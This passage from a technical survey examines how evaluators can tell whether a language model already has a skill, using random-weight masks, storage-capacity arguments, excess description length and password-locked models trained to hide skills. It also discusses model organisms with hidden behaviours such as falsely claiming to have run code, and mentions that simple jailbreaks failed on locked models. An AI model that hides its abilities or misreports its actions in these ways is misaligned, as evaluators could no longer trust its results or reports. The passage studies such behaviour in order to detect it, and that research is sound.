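The Gemma figures are also not quite consistent. When Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with two other models on distress alone, they had to train 15% to 25% of Gemma's adapter to match the result of training all of it. That is three to five times the 5% they give in the comparison with Greek and birds.

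The largest model they tested was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion weights. It sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that trigger this claim, but none that make the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, the false claims reached 64% of their level after training the whole adapter, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

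These budgets are much larger than those in the 2025 experiments. According to Morris and colleagues, even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama3-8B has about 3 million weights. At rank 16, which Kane and colleagues used for Qwen3-14B, a Llama3-8B adapter would have about 48 million weights, and 5% of them would be 2.4 million. Kane and colleagues' results therefore don't test whether 10 to 100 weights can elicit a capability. They also acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour.

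The 993 training runs on the five original model organisms took about 291 hours on a single H100 processor, or roughly 18 minutes each. An evaluator could therefore test many budgets and masks on a model of 8 billion weights.

### The largest models

The largest model used in these random-subset experiments is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but researchers trained random subsets of an added LoRA adapter's weights and left the model's own weights frozen. The largest models on which researchers have trained random subsets of the model's own weights are about a third of that size. For example, Xu and Zhang trained 0.001% of OPT-13B's weights, or about 130,000.

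*SliceFine* (2025) also includes experiments with random masks on LLaMA2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights. Training 1% of each weight matrix at a time gave competitive results on common-sense and mathematics questions. However, the method draws a new mask at regular intervals during training, so the total number of weights that change can be much larger, and the results can't be read as the product of a 1% budget. After 50 independent masks of 1% each, for example, about 39% of the weights would have been free to change at some point.

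For smaller models, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) gives evidence on how much the choice of mask matters. It trained 20 random masks on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, each covering 1% of the weights, or about 5 million. Multiple masks matched or beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K and a sorting task. The experiments used reinforcement learning and trained far more than 100 weights, so they don't show that masks of 10 or 100 weights would agree as well with each other.

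## What a small budget shows about prior knowledge

An evaluator who sees a large gain from training 100 random weights needs a further argument to conclude that the model already had the skill. The argument is that 100 weights can't store much, so most of the trained model's skill must be in the weights that training didn't change. One premise of this argument is hard to check for most tasks, and the evaluator also has to rule out some simpler explanations of the gain.

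### The argument step by step

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* explains its results with a simplified picture in which each trained weight helps to encode access to knowledge about the task. The trained weights work rather like a shelf mark in a library. A few characters are enough to find a long book, but they do not contain the book. As a list of premises and a conclusion, the reasoning is:

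1. Training can change only n weights, each of which takes up b bits. Their values can therefore add at most n × b bits to the model.
2. A random number generator picked the weights, so their positions carry no information about the task.
3. Doing the task at a given level takes K bits, and K is much larger than n × b.
4. After training, the model reaches that level on examples it did not train on.
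5. Most of the K bits were therefore already in the frozen weights.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a way to define K, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score. The program can be much shorter if it has a pretrained model to call on. Writing K_M for its length in that case, a successful random mask shows that

K_M ≤ n × b + s

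where s covers the random seed and the short piece of code that puts the new values into the model. The model's own contribution is K − K_M, which is at least K − n × b − s.

The same paper found that programs of a few kilobytes can adapt pretrained models to perform strongly at mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. A kilobyte is the size of 500 16-bit weights, so a few kilobytes correspond to one or two thousand weights. That is at the low end of the thousands to tens of thousands of weights that recovered 95% of the gap in the 2025 experiments. The agreement is only rough because the two results use different targets.

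Selecting a skill takes far fewer bits than storing one. If a model had a million separate skills, 20 bits would be enough to identify any of them. Donoway and colleagues point out that the question "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If the model can already produce all three, a single example may be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires.

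By this count, even ten 16-bit weights have more than enough capacity to select a skill. Training can't use that capacity efficiently, because it is limited to whatever effects the chosen weights happen to have on the model's answers. Donoway and colleagues note that the information in a weight rarely approaches the limit set by its bit-length. Training therefore probably adds well under n × b bits, which strengthens the argument.

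### Why the positions have to be random

The limit of 1,600 bits for 100 weights of 16 bits covers only their values. If someone picks the 100 positions to suit the task, the choice of positions can carry information too. Singling out one of the roughly 10⁷⁴² sets of 100 weights in a model with a billion takes

log₂(10⁷⁴²) ≈ 2,465 bits

The positions could therefore hold more than the values do. The table gives both limits for a model with a billion weights.

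| Weights trained | Most the values can hold | Most that chosen positions could add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 bits | 277 bits |
| 100 | 1,600 bits | 2,465 bits |
| 1,000 | 16,000 bits | about 21,400 bits |
| 10,000 | 160,000 bits | about 180,500 bits |

If the mask is random, anyone with the same random number generator can rebuild the positions of the trained parameters from the seed, which typically takes 32 or 64 bits. The seed doesn't depend on the task, so those bits don't help the model.

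Trying several masks and reporting the best one adds only a little information about the task. Picking the best of k masks adds at most log₂ k bits, which is about 2.3 bits for five masks and 10 bits for a thousand. Picking the best of six learning rates adds at most another 2.6 bits. These choices can still inflate a score by luck, but they don't weaken the storage argument much.

When gradients choose the mask, it is hard to tell how many of the 2,465 bits its positions actually use. Counting all of them is cautious and raises the limit for 100 weights to about 4,100 bits. Success with a selected mask is therefore weaker evidence of prior knowledge than success with a random one, but it is still evidence, because 4,100 bits is only about half a kilobyte.

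### How many bits a task needs

The third premise says that K is large, and this can be calculated only for certain tasks. Suppose a test consists of four-option questions about unrelated facts, so that no general rule gives the answers. To get a share p of them right, a model needs at least

p log₂(p / 0.25) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / 0.75)

bits per question. This is 0 when p is 25%, which is pure guessing, and 2 when every answer is right. At 60% it is about 0.4. Greenblatt and colleagues used a set of 15,439 problems from MMLU. If the answers really had no pattern, getting 60% of them right would take at least 6,100 bits. A mask of 100 weights could supply no more than 1,600 of those.

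With 10,000 weights, however, the limit is 160,000 bits. That is enough to store all 15,439 answers five times, so the storage argument fails for this test.

A small budget is not needed when the facts are unrelated to each other and the test questions were not in the training data. Training cannot have supplied the answers in that case, however many weights it changed, so a good score is evidence of prior knowledge even after full fine-tuning.

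The storage argument is needed for skills that follow a rule, such as multiplication or programming, because training examples can teach a rule that then works on new questions. But K is hard to estimate for these skills. A program for long multiplication can fit in 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, which is the limit for 100 weights. A neural network can't run such a program directly, and training would probably need far more than 1,600 bits to build the same procedure from scattered changes to its weights. Nobody has proved this, though, and no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task. For rule-based skills, the third premise therefore depends on experiments with suitable controls.

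### One number can hold a whole dataset

A critic might reply that the number of trained weights means nothing, because one number can store as much as anyone likes. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that the formula

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

can reproduce any list of data to any chosen precision. Only α has to be fitted to the data, while τ sets the number of bits per value. With different values of α, the formula draws animals, reproduces a recording of a man saying "Hello world" and produces small colour pictures.

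Boué also describes a simpler version of the construction that shows how this works. The values 0.25, 0.6875 and 0.5 are 0.0100, 0.1011 and 0.1000 in binary. Joining the digits after the points gives α = 0.010010111000 in binary, or 0.294921875 in decimal, which is within 1/16 of the first value. Multiplying α by 16 moves its binary digits four places to the left, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.71875, which is within 1/16 of the second value. Repeating both steps leaves 0.5, the third value.

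All the data is in the digits of α, so α has to be very long. Boué calculates that storing 1,000 values of 8 bits each takes about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits. A 16-bit weight has room for only two such values. The objection therefore defeats an argument based on the number of weights, but not one based on the number of bits. A study that reports its budget should also report the precision of the trained weights, because 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits at 16-bit precision and 3,200 bits at 32-bit precision.

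Boué also points out that we cannot expect the formula to generalise, because it only reproduces what someone put into it. A model that only stored its training examples in this way would fail the fourth premise, which requires a good score on new examples.

As a control, the evaluator shuffles the labels, giving each training question the answer to a different question, so the model can fit the data only by memorising it. The number of answers it memorises shows how much the trained weights can store in practice. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, a network memorised 50,000 random digit labels with 90% accuracy using 190,000 trained numbers. By the same kind of calculation as for the four-option test, that is about 127,000 bits, or 0.7 bits per trained number. Their method trained random directions in a network without pretraining, so a random mask in a language model might store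 more or less per trained number.

An evaluator could also tighten the limit after training by rounding the changes to the chosen weights more coarsely. If the model keeps its score with 4 bits per change, the changes to 100 weights hold at most 400 bits.

### Easy tasks and short rules

Some tasks require so little information that a network can learn them on a small budget without pretraining. For example, such networks have learned to classify handwritten digits with 750 trained numbers. Text tasks can be easy too. A program that looks for 100 opinion words in a film review, such as "dull" or "moving", and gives each an adjustable score might judge reviews reasonably well without training on any other text.

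The obvious control is to train the same number of weights in a randomly initialised model of the same design. If that model does as well as the pretrained one, the task is simply easy. This control has been standard in work on random subspaces since 2018, but the abstract of the 2025 paper does not mention it or any of the other controls discussed here.

For language models, a randomly initialized model is also a weak control. It can't read English, so training 100 of its weights will fail on nearly any text task. That failure shows the task needs something from pretraining, which might be just the ability to read the question.

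A closer comparison uses a checkpoint from earlier in the same model's pretraining, or a second model whose pretraining text left out the relevant subject. Aghajanyan and colleagues made the first kind of comparison when they measured RoBERTa during pretraining, though they used random directions instead of random masks.

Even with a good control, success on a small budget doesn't show whether the model already had a skill or only its parts. Suppose the task is to answer "yes" if a review mentions an animal and the review's third word is longer than its second. A model is unlikely to have seen this rule in pretraining. But a model that knows English already has most of the abilities the rule requires, and stating the rule takes only a few hundred bits. If a small budget is enough to learn the task, the training has taught the model to combine abilities it already had.

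The storage argument can't distinguish eliciting a skill the model already had from combining parts it already had into a new skill, since in both cases most of the information was in the model beforehand. The difference may not matter much to an evaluator worried about misuse, because if 1,600 bits are enough to produce a dangerous skill, other people may also be able to produce it with little effort.

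### Learning only how to answer

Training a few weights might also raise the score just by teaching the model to answer in the right format. Suppose a four-option test accepts only the letters A to D, and a pretrained model gives one of them 40% of the time, choosing at random, so it scores 10%. If training 100 weights teaches it to always give one of these letters, it scores 25% by guessing. If full fine-tuning reaches 40%, training those 100 weights has produced half of the full improvement without using any knowledge of the subject.

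One control is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt without training any weights. The examples show the model what an answer should look like. If prompting alone raises the score to 25%, that is the fair starting point, and training 100 weights to reach the same 25% has recovered nothing.

Few-shot prompts can elicit knowledge as well as the right format, so using them to measure the starting score may hide some of what fine-tuning elicits. But they don't always elicit knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues gave their password-locked mathematics model one to ten solved problems in the prompt, and it still did badly unless the prompt also contained the password. Two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) also failed, but fine-tuning on a few good solutions worked. Few-shot prompting is a good baseline for a skill hidden this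 way because it supplies the format without eliciting the skill.

Training on shuffled labels is also useful here, because wrong answers in the right format can teach the model the format but not the subject. Any gain from it therefore measures the effect of format. In a 2026 preview of results from a companion paper, Donoway and colleagues report that their measure of learned information, in bits, dropped to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels. The preview does not involve random masks.

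Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar check by fine-tuning their locked models on more of the poor answers the models had already learned to imitate. This unexpectedly raised the number of correct answers slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was strongest when they trained for four times as long. So some of the improvement after fine-tuning can come from merely disturbing the model, but most of the gain in their experiments needed good demonstrations.

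### When full fine-tuning is a poor reference

Performance gap recovered overstates what a small budget achieves if full fine-tuning falls short of the model's best score. That best score is unknown for ordinary models, but a password-locked model's score with the password is a good estimate of it. On one of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, full fine-tuning on reference explanations never came close to the score with the password. They think this is because they had produced the hidden skill with reinforcement learning, which had worked better than imitating the reference explanations. The locked model did reach the higher score when they later trained it on samples from the model with the stronger skill.

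The quality of the demonstrations matters on other tasks too. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama-7B scored higher than Llama-7B, but usually well below the score with the password. Training on more of these answers did not close the gap.

A weak reference distorts the percentages more than it weakens the storage argument. That argument depends on the raw score a model reaches after training adds at most 1,600 bits, and a weak reference doesn't lower that score. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw scores with the share of the gap, and use the best score any method has reached as the reference, rather than the result of a single fine-tuning run.

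### A large budget is weak evidence of absence

If a model needs a million trained weights to do a task, it may lack the skill, or the training may have been inefficient at drawing out a skill it already had. We can't use the storage argument to determine which, because it assumes that K is much larger than the limit of n × b, and that no longer holds when the limit is high.

Training can fail to elicit a skill that a model certainly has. In one version of their password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to produce random text unless given a password. Reinforcement learning then failed because the models never produced a good answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations unlocked models of the same kind with only slightly more data than usual. An evaluator who had tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the skill was missing.

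The budget also depends on when in training a model is tested. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* examined language models at different points in training. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but reaching it often took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, less than a kilobyte was enough. A megabyte holds 500,000 16-bit weights, and a kilobyte holds 500. Post-training may have made existing knowledge easier to reach, or it may have taught the model something new, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the program's length.

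To interpret a large budget, an evaluator needs to know what budgets the same training method requires for skills known to be present and skills known to be absent. For absent skills, the evaluator could invent a notation or code that appears nowhere in the pretraining text. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 skills of each kind, and 18 of the present skills need fewer than 10,000 weights, while the other two and all 20 absent skills need more. If a new skill needs more than 10,000, and it was equally likely beforehand to be present or absent, the chance that it is present falls from 50% to about 9%. If only 10 of the 20 present skills had needed fewer than 10,000 weights, the chance would be about 33%.

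In the companion experiments to the 2026 theory paper, Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a missing skill beforehand made the later training look like elicitation and cut the information it required by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also uses controlled experiments to link its patterns to prior knowledge. Both results concern bits of information, so they support the reasoning behind the small-budget test but do not show how many random weights are needed for a skill the model already has or one it lacks.

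### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Password-locked models are a good place to test the method because the experimenter knows that the skill is present. Greenblatt and colleagues added password locks to open models with about 7 billion weights. They usually used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as the password and put it at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They put a wrong password in 80% of the training prompts that lacked the right one, so that the model would respond only to the right password.

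The table shows how well fine-tuning without the password unlocked the models on the four main tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model imitated | Result of fine-tuning on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password after a few examples |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password after a few examples |
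| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Quick improvement, but well short of the score with the password |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Most of the hidden performance after a few hundred examples |

On the three tasks with written answers, fine-tuning on 512 examples was not much better than fine-tuning on 4. MMLU probably needed more examples because each answer is a choice among four options, which gives the model less information and is easier to memorise.

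The skill also came back on problems unlike the training examples. In one experiment, the researchers locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on only one, and its performance on the other usually recovered too. Training on algebra alone also restored performance on geometry and number theory. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, though the results varied between subjects on MMLU. Programming examples could hardly have taught the model geometry, so the training must have restored access to skills it already had.

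These experiments limited the number of examples, which restricts information much as limiting the number of weights does. An answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so 512 MMLU answers carry at most 1,024 bits, not counting anything the model learns from the questions. Adding a mask of 100 weights would not lower this limit, because 100 weights can hold 1,600 bits. The mask becomes the tighter limit when the evaluator has thousands of examples or when each example is a long piece of text.

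Greenblatt and colleagues trained every weight in the locked models, so their results do not show how many random weights would unlock them. Kane and colleagues came closer with their random-mask experiments, but they looked for hidden tendencies rather than skills, and their method worked best when they trained several per cent of the trainable weights rather than a few dozen weights.

Testing random masks on password-locked models would take a modest amount of compute. Each supervised run for the three tasks with written answers took about one hour on an H100 processor, so a search over five budgets, six learning rates and three masks would take roughly 90 hours per task if the runs took equally long. The search would probably need higher learning rates than the original one. For those tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000015 with Lion, a training algorithm that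 moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step. After 1,000 steps, a weight could move only about 0.0015, which is probably far too little if only 100 weights can change.

Recovering a hidden skill would also be easier in a password-locked model than in a natural one. The lock may be a simple check for the password, which a small change to the network could disable. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural hidden skills may depend on context in more complicated ways. These skills may also be less prominent than one that researchers have just trained the model to perform.

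The number of examples needed to unlock a hidden skill depends on how the model came to hide it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained networks of 18 million weights to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Networks that learned the skill and the lock together from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned the skill first and the lock afterwards. A budget measured on models locked by fine-tuning is therefore likely to be too low for skills that pretraining itself left hidden.

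## 2026: measuring bits instead of counting weights

The number of trained weights limits how much information training can add to a model, but the amount actually added can be much smaller. SmolLM3, an open language model, has about 3 billion weights, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts the training data for GSM8K's mathematics problems at about 30 million bits. Given the original model and the training program, those 30 million bits are enough to rebuild the fully fine-tuned model. Training therefore added at most about 0.01 bits per weight, even though every weight could change.

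A mask of 100 weights has the same problem on a smaller scale. Training might use it to switch on a single behaviour, such as answering in French, or to store as much detail as the weights can hold. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure the information itself, using excess description length (EDL), the number of bits of generalisable information that a model takes from its training data. Calculating it requires only the training and test losses.

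### From loss to bits

If a model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss in bits is −log₂ p. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 2 bits, and 87% gives about 0.2. A compression program that uses the model's predictions needs about that many bits to store the answer, so better predictions allow more compression.

For n training examples, the definition is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

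where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on test examples from the same source. The model may go through the training data several times, but the sum includes only the first pass.

Suppose two hypothetical runs each use 100 examples and end at a test loss of 0.2 bits. In the fast run, the loss is 2 bits on the first example and 0.2 on the other 99. The sum is 21.8 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits. In the slow run, the loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2, averaging 1.1 bits, so the sum is about 110 bits and the EDL is about 90 bits.

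Both models improved by the same amount and would get the same test score. The slow model took about 50 times as much information from the data, which is what we would expect if the fast model already had the skill and the slow one had to learn it.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of the model and agree on every detail of the training. Alice has the questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice uses the current model to compress the first answer and sends it. Bob decodes it with his copy, both train on it, and they move to the next. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

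The sum in the formula is the length of Alice's whole message. Alice would need to send part of it even if Bob already had the finished model, because that model still makes errors. For n new questions, this part would be about n × L bits. Subtracting it from the sum gives EDL, the length of the part that improved Bob's model.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), makes a related distinction between the length of a model's description and the length of the data's description given that model. The first length depends on how much knowledge of the task the learner already contains. For example, the rule "translate into French" takes a much shorter description for a model pretrained on French than for one trained without any French.

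### How the amount of data changes the result

A single EDL figure can be misleading, so the table extends the two runs to other amounts of data, assuming the model goes through the examples once and updates after each one.

| Training examples | Fast run: EDL | Per example | Slow run: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 bits | 0.18 | 0.9 bits | 0.09 |
| 50 | 1.8 bits | 0.036 | 22.5 bits | 0.45 |
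| 100 | 1.8 bits | 0.018 | 90 bits | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1.8 bits | 0.009 | 90 bits | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 bits | 0.0018 | 90 bits | 0.09 |

With 10 examples, the fast run has the larger EDL, because the slow model has learned almost nothing yet. A low EDL is a sign of elicitation only if the model has also improved a lot.

The change in EDL per example as the dataset grows is more informative. It falls from the start in the fast run, but rises and then falls in the slow run. Donoway and colleagues propose the first pattern as the signature of elicitation and the second as the signature of teaching, and they use several toy models to show where the patterns come from.

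One of these describes a task made of many separate concepts. Every training example shows one concept, chosen at random, and the model does well on a concept once it has seen it. If there are K concepts and learning one saves Δ bits per question about it, then after n examples the expected value is roughly

EDL = Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of 2 bits, EDL per example rises from 0.09 bits after 10 examples to 0.53 after 100, peaks at about 0.60 after 179, and falls to 0.20 by 1,000. Early examples add little to EDL because most test questions are about concepts the model hasn't seen, and late ones add little because they repeat what it knows. At the peak, the model has seen about 83% of the concepts. Seeing all of them takes 519 examples on average.

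A related toy model covers skills that matter for only some questions. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the questions lowers the average test loss by π × Δ. If it saves 5 bits on 1% of the questions, the average falls by 0.05 bits. An evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous skill would therefore need to measure it on a set of questions that require it.

### Random labels and decisive examples

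If the training answers are random, they don't help with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero for a model that starts with sensible probabilities. For example, with 100 four-option questions and random answers, each answer takes 2 bits to encode when the model first processes it, and the answer to a new question still takes 2 bits after training, so EDL is 200 − 200 = 0. This holds even if the model memorises all 100 answers, as long as memorising them doesn't make its predictions on new questions worse.

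*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar quantity, prequential regret, which does include memorised answers. It subtracts the final model's loss on the training answers instead of its loss on test questions. In the same example, a model that had memorised everything would have a regret of 200 bits. EDL is the better measure of a skill that carries over to new questions, but regret is more informative about how much information training had to fit into the weights.

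A single example can be enough when the model already has a short list of candidate rules. Suppose it assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer then has a probability of 1/8, so it takes 3 bits to encode. After training on it, the model can follow the right rule every time. If its test loss is then zero, EDL for that one example is 3 bits, however many new questions the model can now answer.

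Donoway and colleagues also argue that even a yes-or-no answer can remove many bits of uncertainty. That is true only if the answer is surprising. If just one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies that rule and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. But the model had given "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding that answer also takes 10 bits. If those probabilities are right, the answer will nearly always be "no", which eliminates only one rule. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't carry more than 1 bit.

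Their formal result is also narrower than it looks, because it assumes that exactly one rule fits the observed answer and that equally many rules fit every possible answer. Both can be true only if there are as many possible answers as rules. Long written answers meet this condition more easily than multiple-choice ones, which may partly explain why Greenblatt and colleagues needed far fewer of them to unlock a hidden skill.

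### Format learning

EDL counts anything the model learns that improves its predictions, including the format of the answer. Suppose every training answer begins "The answer is", and encoding these words with the untrained model takes 10 bits. If one example is enough for the model to learn the phrase, the phrase adds 10 bits to EDL, which is 1 bit per example in a set of 10 and 0.01 bits per example in a set of 1,000.

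EDL per example can therefore fall at first, as the format's contribution is spread over more examples, and then rise as the model learns the skill itself. An evaluator who stopped during the fall would see the pattern expected from elicitation, even though further training would teach the model something new.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Alternatively, the evaluator can deal with the format first, for example with clear instructions or few-shot prompting.

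### What else can change EDL

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and the task. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a strength, because some training methods extract information more efficiently than others, and they recommend using the same algorithm throughout a comparison. But this dependence is also a serious source of error for an evaluator. The fast and slow runs above could come from the same model trained at two learning rates. At a very low rate, even a skill the model already had would emerge gradually, and EDL would be high.

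Batch size may matter even more, because EDL uses the loss on every example in a batch before the model updates on that batch. In the fast run, a batch of 10 would include ten losses of 2 bits instead of one, so EDL would be 18 bits instead of 1.8. With all 100 examples in one batch, it would be 180 bits. The slow run would also come to 180 bits if further passes through the data brought its test loss down to 0.2, so EDL would no longer distinguish the two runs.

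EDL is also not strictly limited by what the trained weights can hold. If a single 16-bit weight works as a switch for a skill, and a low learning rate moves it slowly over 100 examples, EDL could be 90 bits, even though Alice could have sent Bob the weight's new value in 16. This is because, as Yang and colleagues put it, every bit of her message encodes labels, and none directly encodes the weights. EDL is close to the amount of information stored only if training is efficient.

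It can even be negative if training continues for so long that the final model does worse on new questions than it did on average during the first pass. A single measurement is only an estimate, because a different sample or order of examples would give a different total. Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting its variance, especially for small datasets.

"Generalisable" here means that the information helps on test questions from the same source as the training data, so it can include shortcuts. Marty and colleagues give the example of sorting pictures into water birds and land birds, where a model can do quite well by detecting water in the background. If the test pictures had the same backgrounds, EDL would count this shortcut as information about birds. The researchers' theory predicts that learners rely on such simple clues when data is scarce and switch to more complex, more accurate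 ones when there is enough data to justify the added complexity.

The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so Alice has no fixed list of correct answers to send. Donoway and colleagues leave an extension to reinforcement learning for later work.

### Tests on language models

The theory paper previews results on real models from a companion paper, which appears to be *Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. The preview lists Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, named after a collection of children's stories in simple English. The researchers probably included TinyStories-1B because a model trained on such stories knows little about most tasks.

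In the preview, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation as the dataset grew, but for teaching it rose at first. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one.) These patterns held across the models for arithmetic and reasoning tasks. *Bits That Count* lists more kinds of task, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It reports that in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance.

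The strongest evidence that the patterns reflect prior knowledge is the pre-teaching experiment mentioned earlier. Once the model had learned a missing skill such as multiplication, its pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation. The task was the same both times, so its difficulty can't explain the change.

This test is more convincing than a comparison between two different tasks, but a model that has just learned multiplication in a separate round of training may hold the skill in a very accessible form. Knowledge picked up from scattered pretraining text could be harder to reach, and its EDL might fall between the two patterns.

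### Bits per trainable weight

Dividing EDL by the number of trained weights gives the bits per trainable weight. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when this figure passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight for elicitation and above 1 for teaching.

These thresholds can turn an EDL into a rough minimum number of weights, by dividing the first by the second.

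| | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | 1.8 bits | 90 bits |
| Threshold per weight | 0.01 to 0.1 bits | above 1 bit |
| Weights needed | 18 to 180 | fewer than 90 |

The two ranges overlap. The fast run needs far less information, but each weight can apparently take in far less before performance suffers, so the two differences roughly cancel. If these figures are typical, the number of weights alone would not show which model already had the skill.

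This is a problem for the proposal in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that the number of trained weights might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. The number can separate them only if the difference in EDL is larger than the difference in thresholds, which is roughly a factor of 100 according to the preview. For example, a skill that took 3 bits to elicit would need 30 to 300 weights, while one that took 30,000 bits to teach, at 2 bits per weight, would need 15,000 weights, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

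*Bits That Count* states in its abstract that elicitation takes "orders of magnitude less information" than teaching for comparable performance, but the abstract does not give the number of orders. Two would leave the budgets about equal, while four would leave a clear gap.

The calculation also applies the thresholds beyond the evidence for them. Donoway and colleagues discuss them mainly for LoRA and similar methods, which train many more weights than a small random mask. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models in common use, has about 550,000 weights and would need an EDL of 5,500 bits to reach 0.01 bits per weight. So the low thresholds may well come from tasks with totals much larger than 1.8 bits, and nobody knows whether they hold for a mask of 100 weights.

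The cause of the low threshold is also unclear, and Donoway and colleagues call its theoretical basis an open question. An adapter may need a minimum number of weights to steer the model, however little information the task requires. Suppose performance always drops when the adapter has fewer than 100 weights. The threshold would then be 0.02 bits per weight for a task with an EDL of 2 bits, and 2 bits per weight for a task with an EDL of 200 bits. This hundredfold difference would reflect only the difference in EDL, because the number of weights is the same.

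Repeating the pre-teaching experiment with random masks could settle whether counting weights is a useful test. The theory paper reports that pre-teaching also lowered the bits-per-weight thresholds by more than a factor of 10. If the total EDL fell by the same factor, the number of weights needed would stay the same, and the count would not reflect the change in what the model knew. If the number of weights also fell sharply, counting them would be a useful test.

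### How much an adapter can store

Direct measurements of storage help explain the two thresholds. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences have no pattern, so the model can only compress them further by memorising them. If the trained model compresses a sequence to 100 bits, it has stored 604 bits of it.

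They increased the number of sequences until the total information stored stopped growing. The table shows the results after 256,000 training steps on a small 2.2-million-weight model pretrained on Wikipedia text. The MLP layers, unlike the attention layers, process each position in the text separately.

| What they trained | Trained weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
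| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 trained vectors placed before the text | 36,000 | 0.19 |

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) tested whole models on facts such as the capital of a country, and found that they can store about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight. The LoRA figures are close to this estimate.

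The teaching threshold, somewhat over 1 bit per weight, is of the same order as these capacities. An adapter storing a new skill may therefore do worse than full fine-tuning because it runs out of capacity. That can't explain the elicitation threshold, which is 20 to 340 times lower than LoRA's measured capacity. An adapter at 0.01 bits per weight is nearly empty by this measure, so something other than storage must be limiting its performance, such as too few weights in useful places or training that stopped too early.

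The comparison is loose because Tan and colleagues counted memorised noise, for which EDL would be about zero. They also measured how much an adapter can hold on a pure memorisation task, and ordinary fine-tuning uses much less. When they trained a 2.2-million-weight adapter on 2,000 addition problems, accuracy rose from 77% to about 95%, and the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. That is less than 0.0001 bits per weight, though this figure excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general.

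The number of bits stored per weight also depended on where the weights were. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per weight, while an attention adapter of nearly the same size stored 0.53. Tan and colleagues suspect that a different training setup might narrow this gap. Still, Xu and Zhang put all their random masks in attention layers, and masks spread over the whole model might hold more per weight. Nobody has measured bits per weight for random masks. At 2 bits per weight, a mask of 100 weights would hold about 200 bits, well below the 1,600-bit limit from the storage argument.

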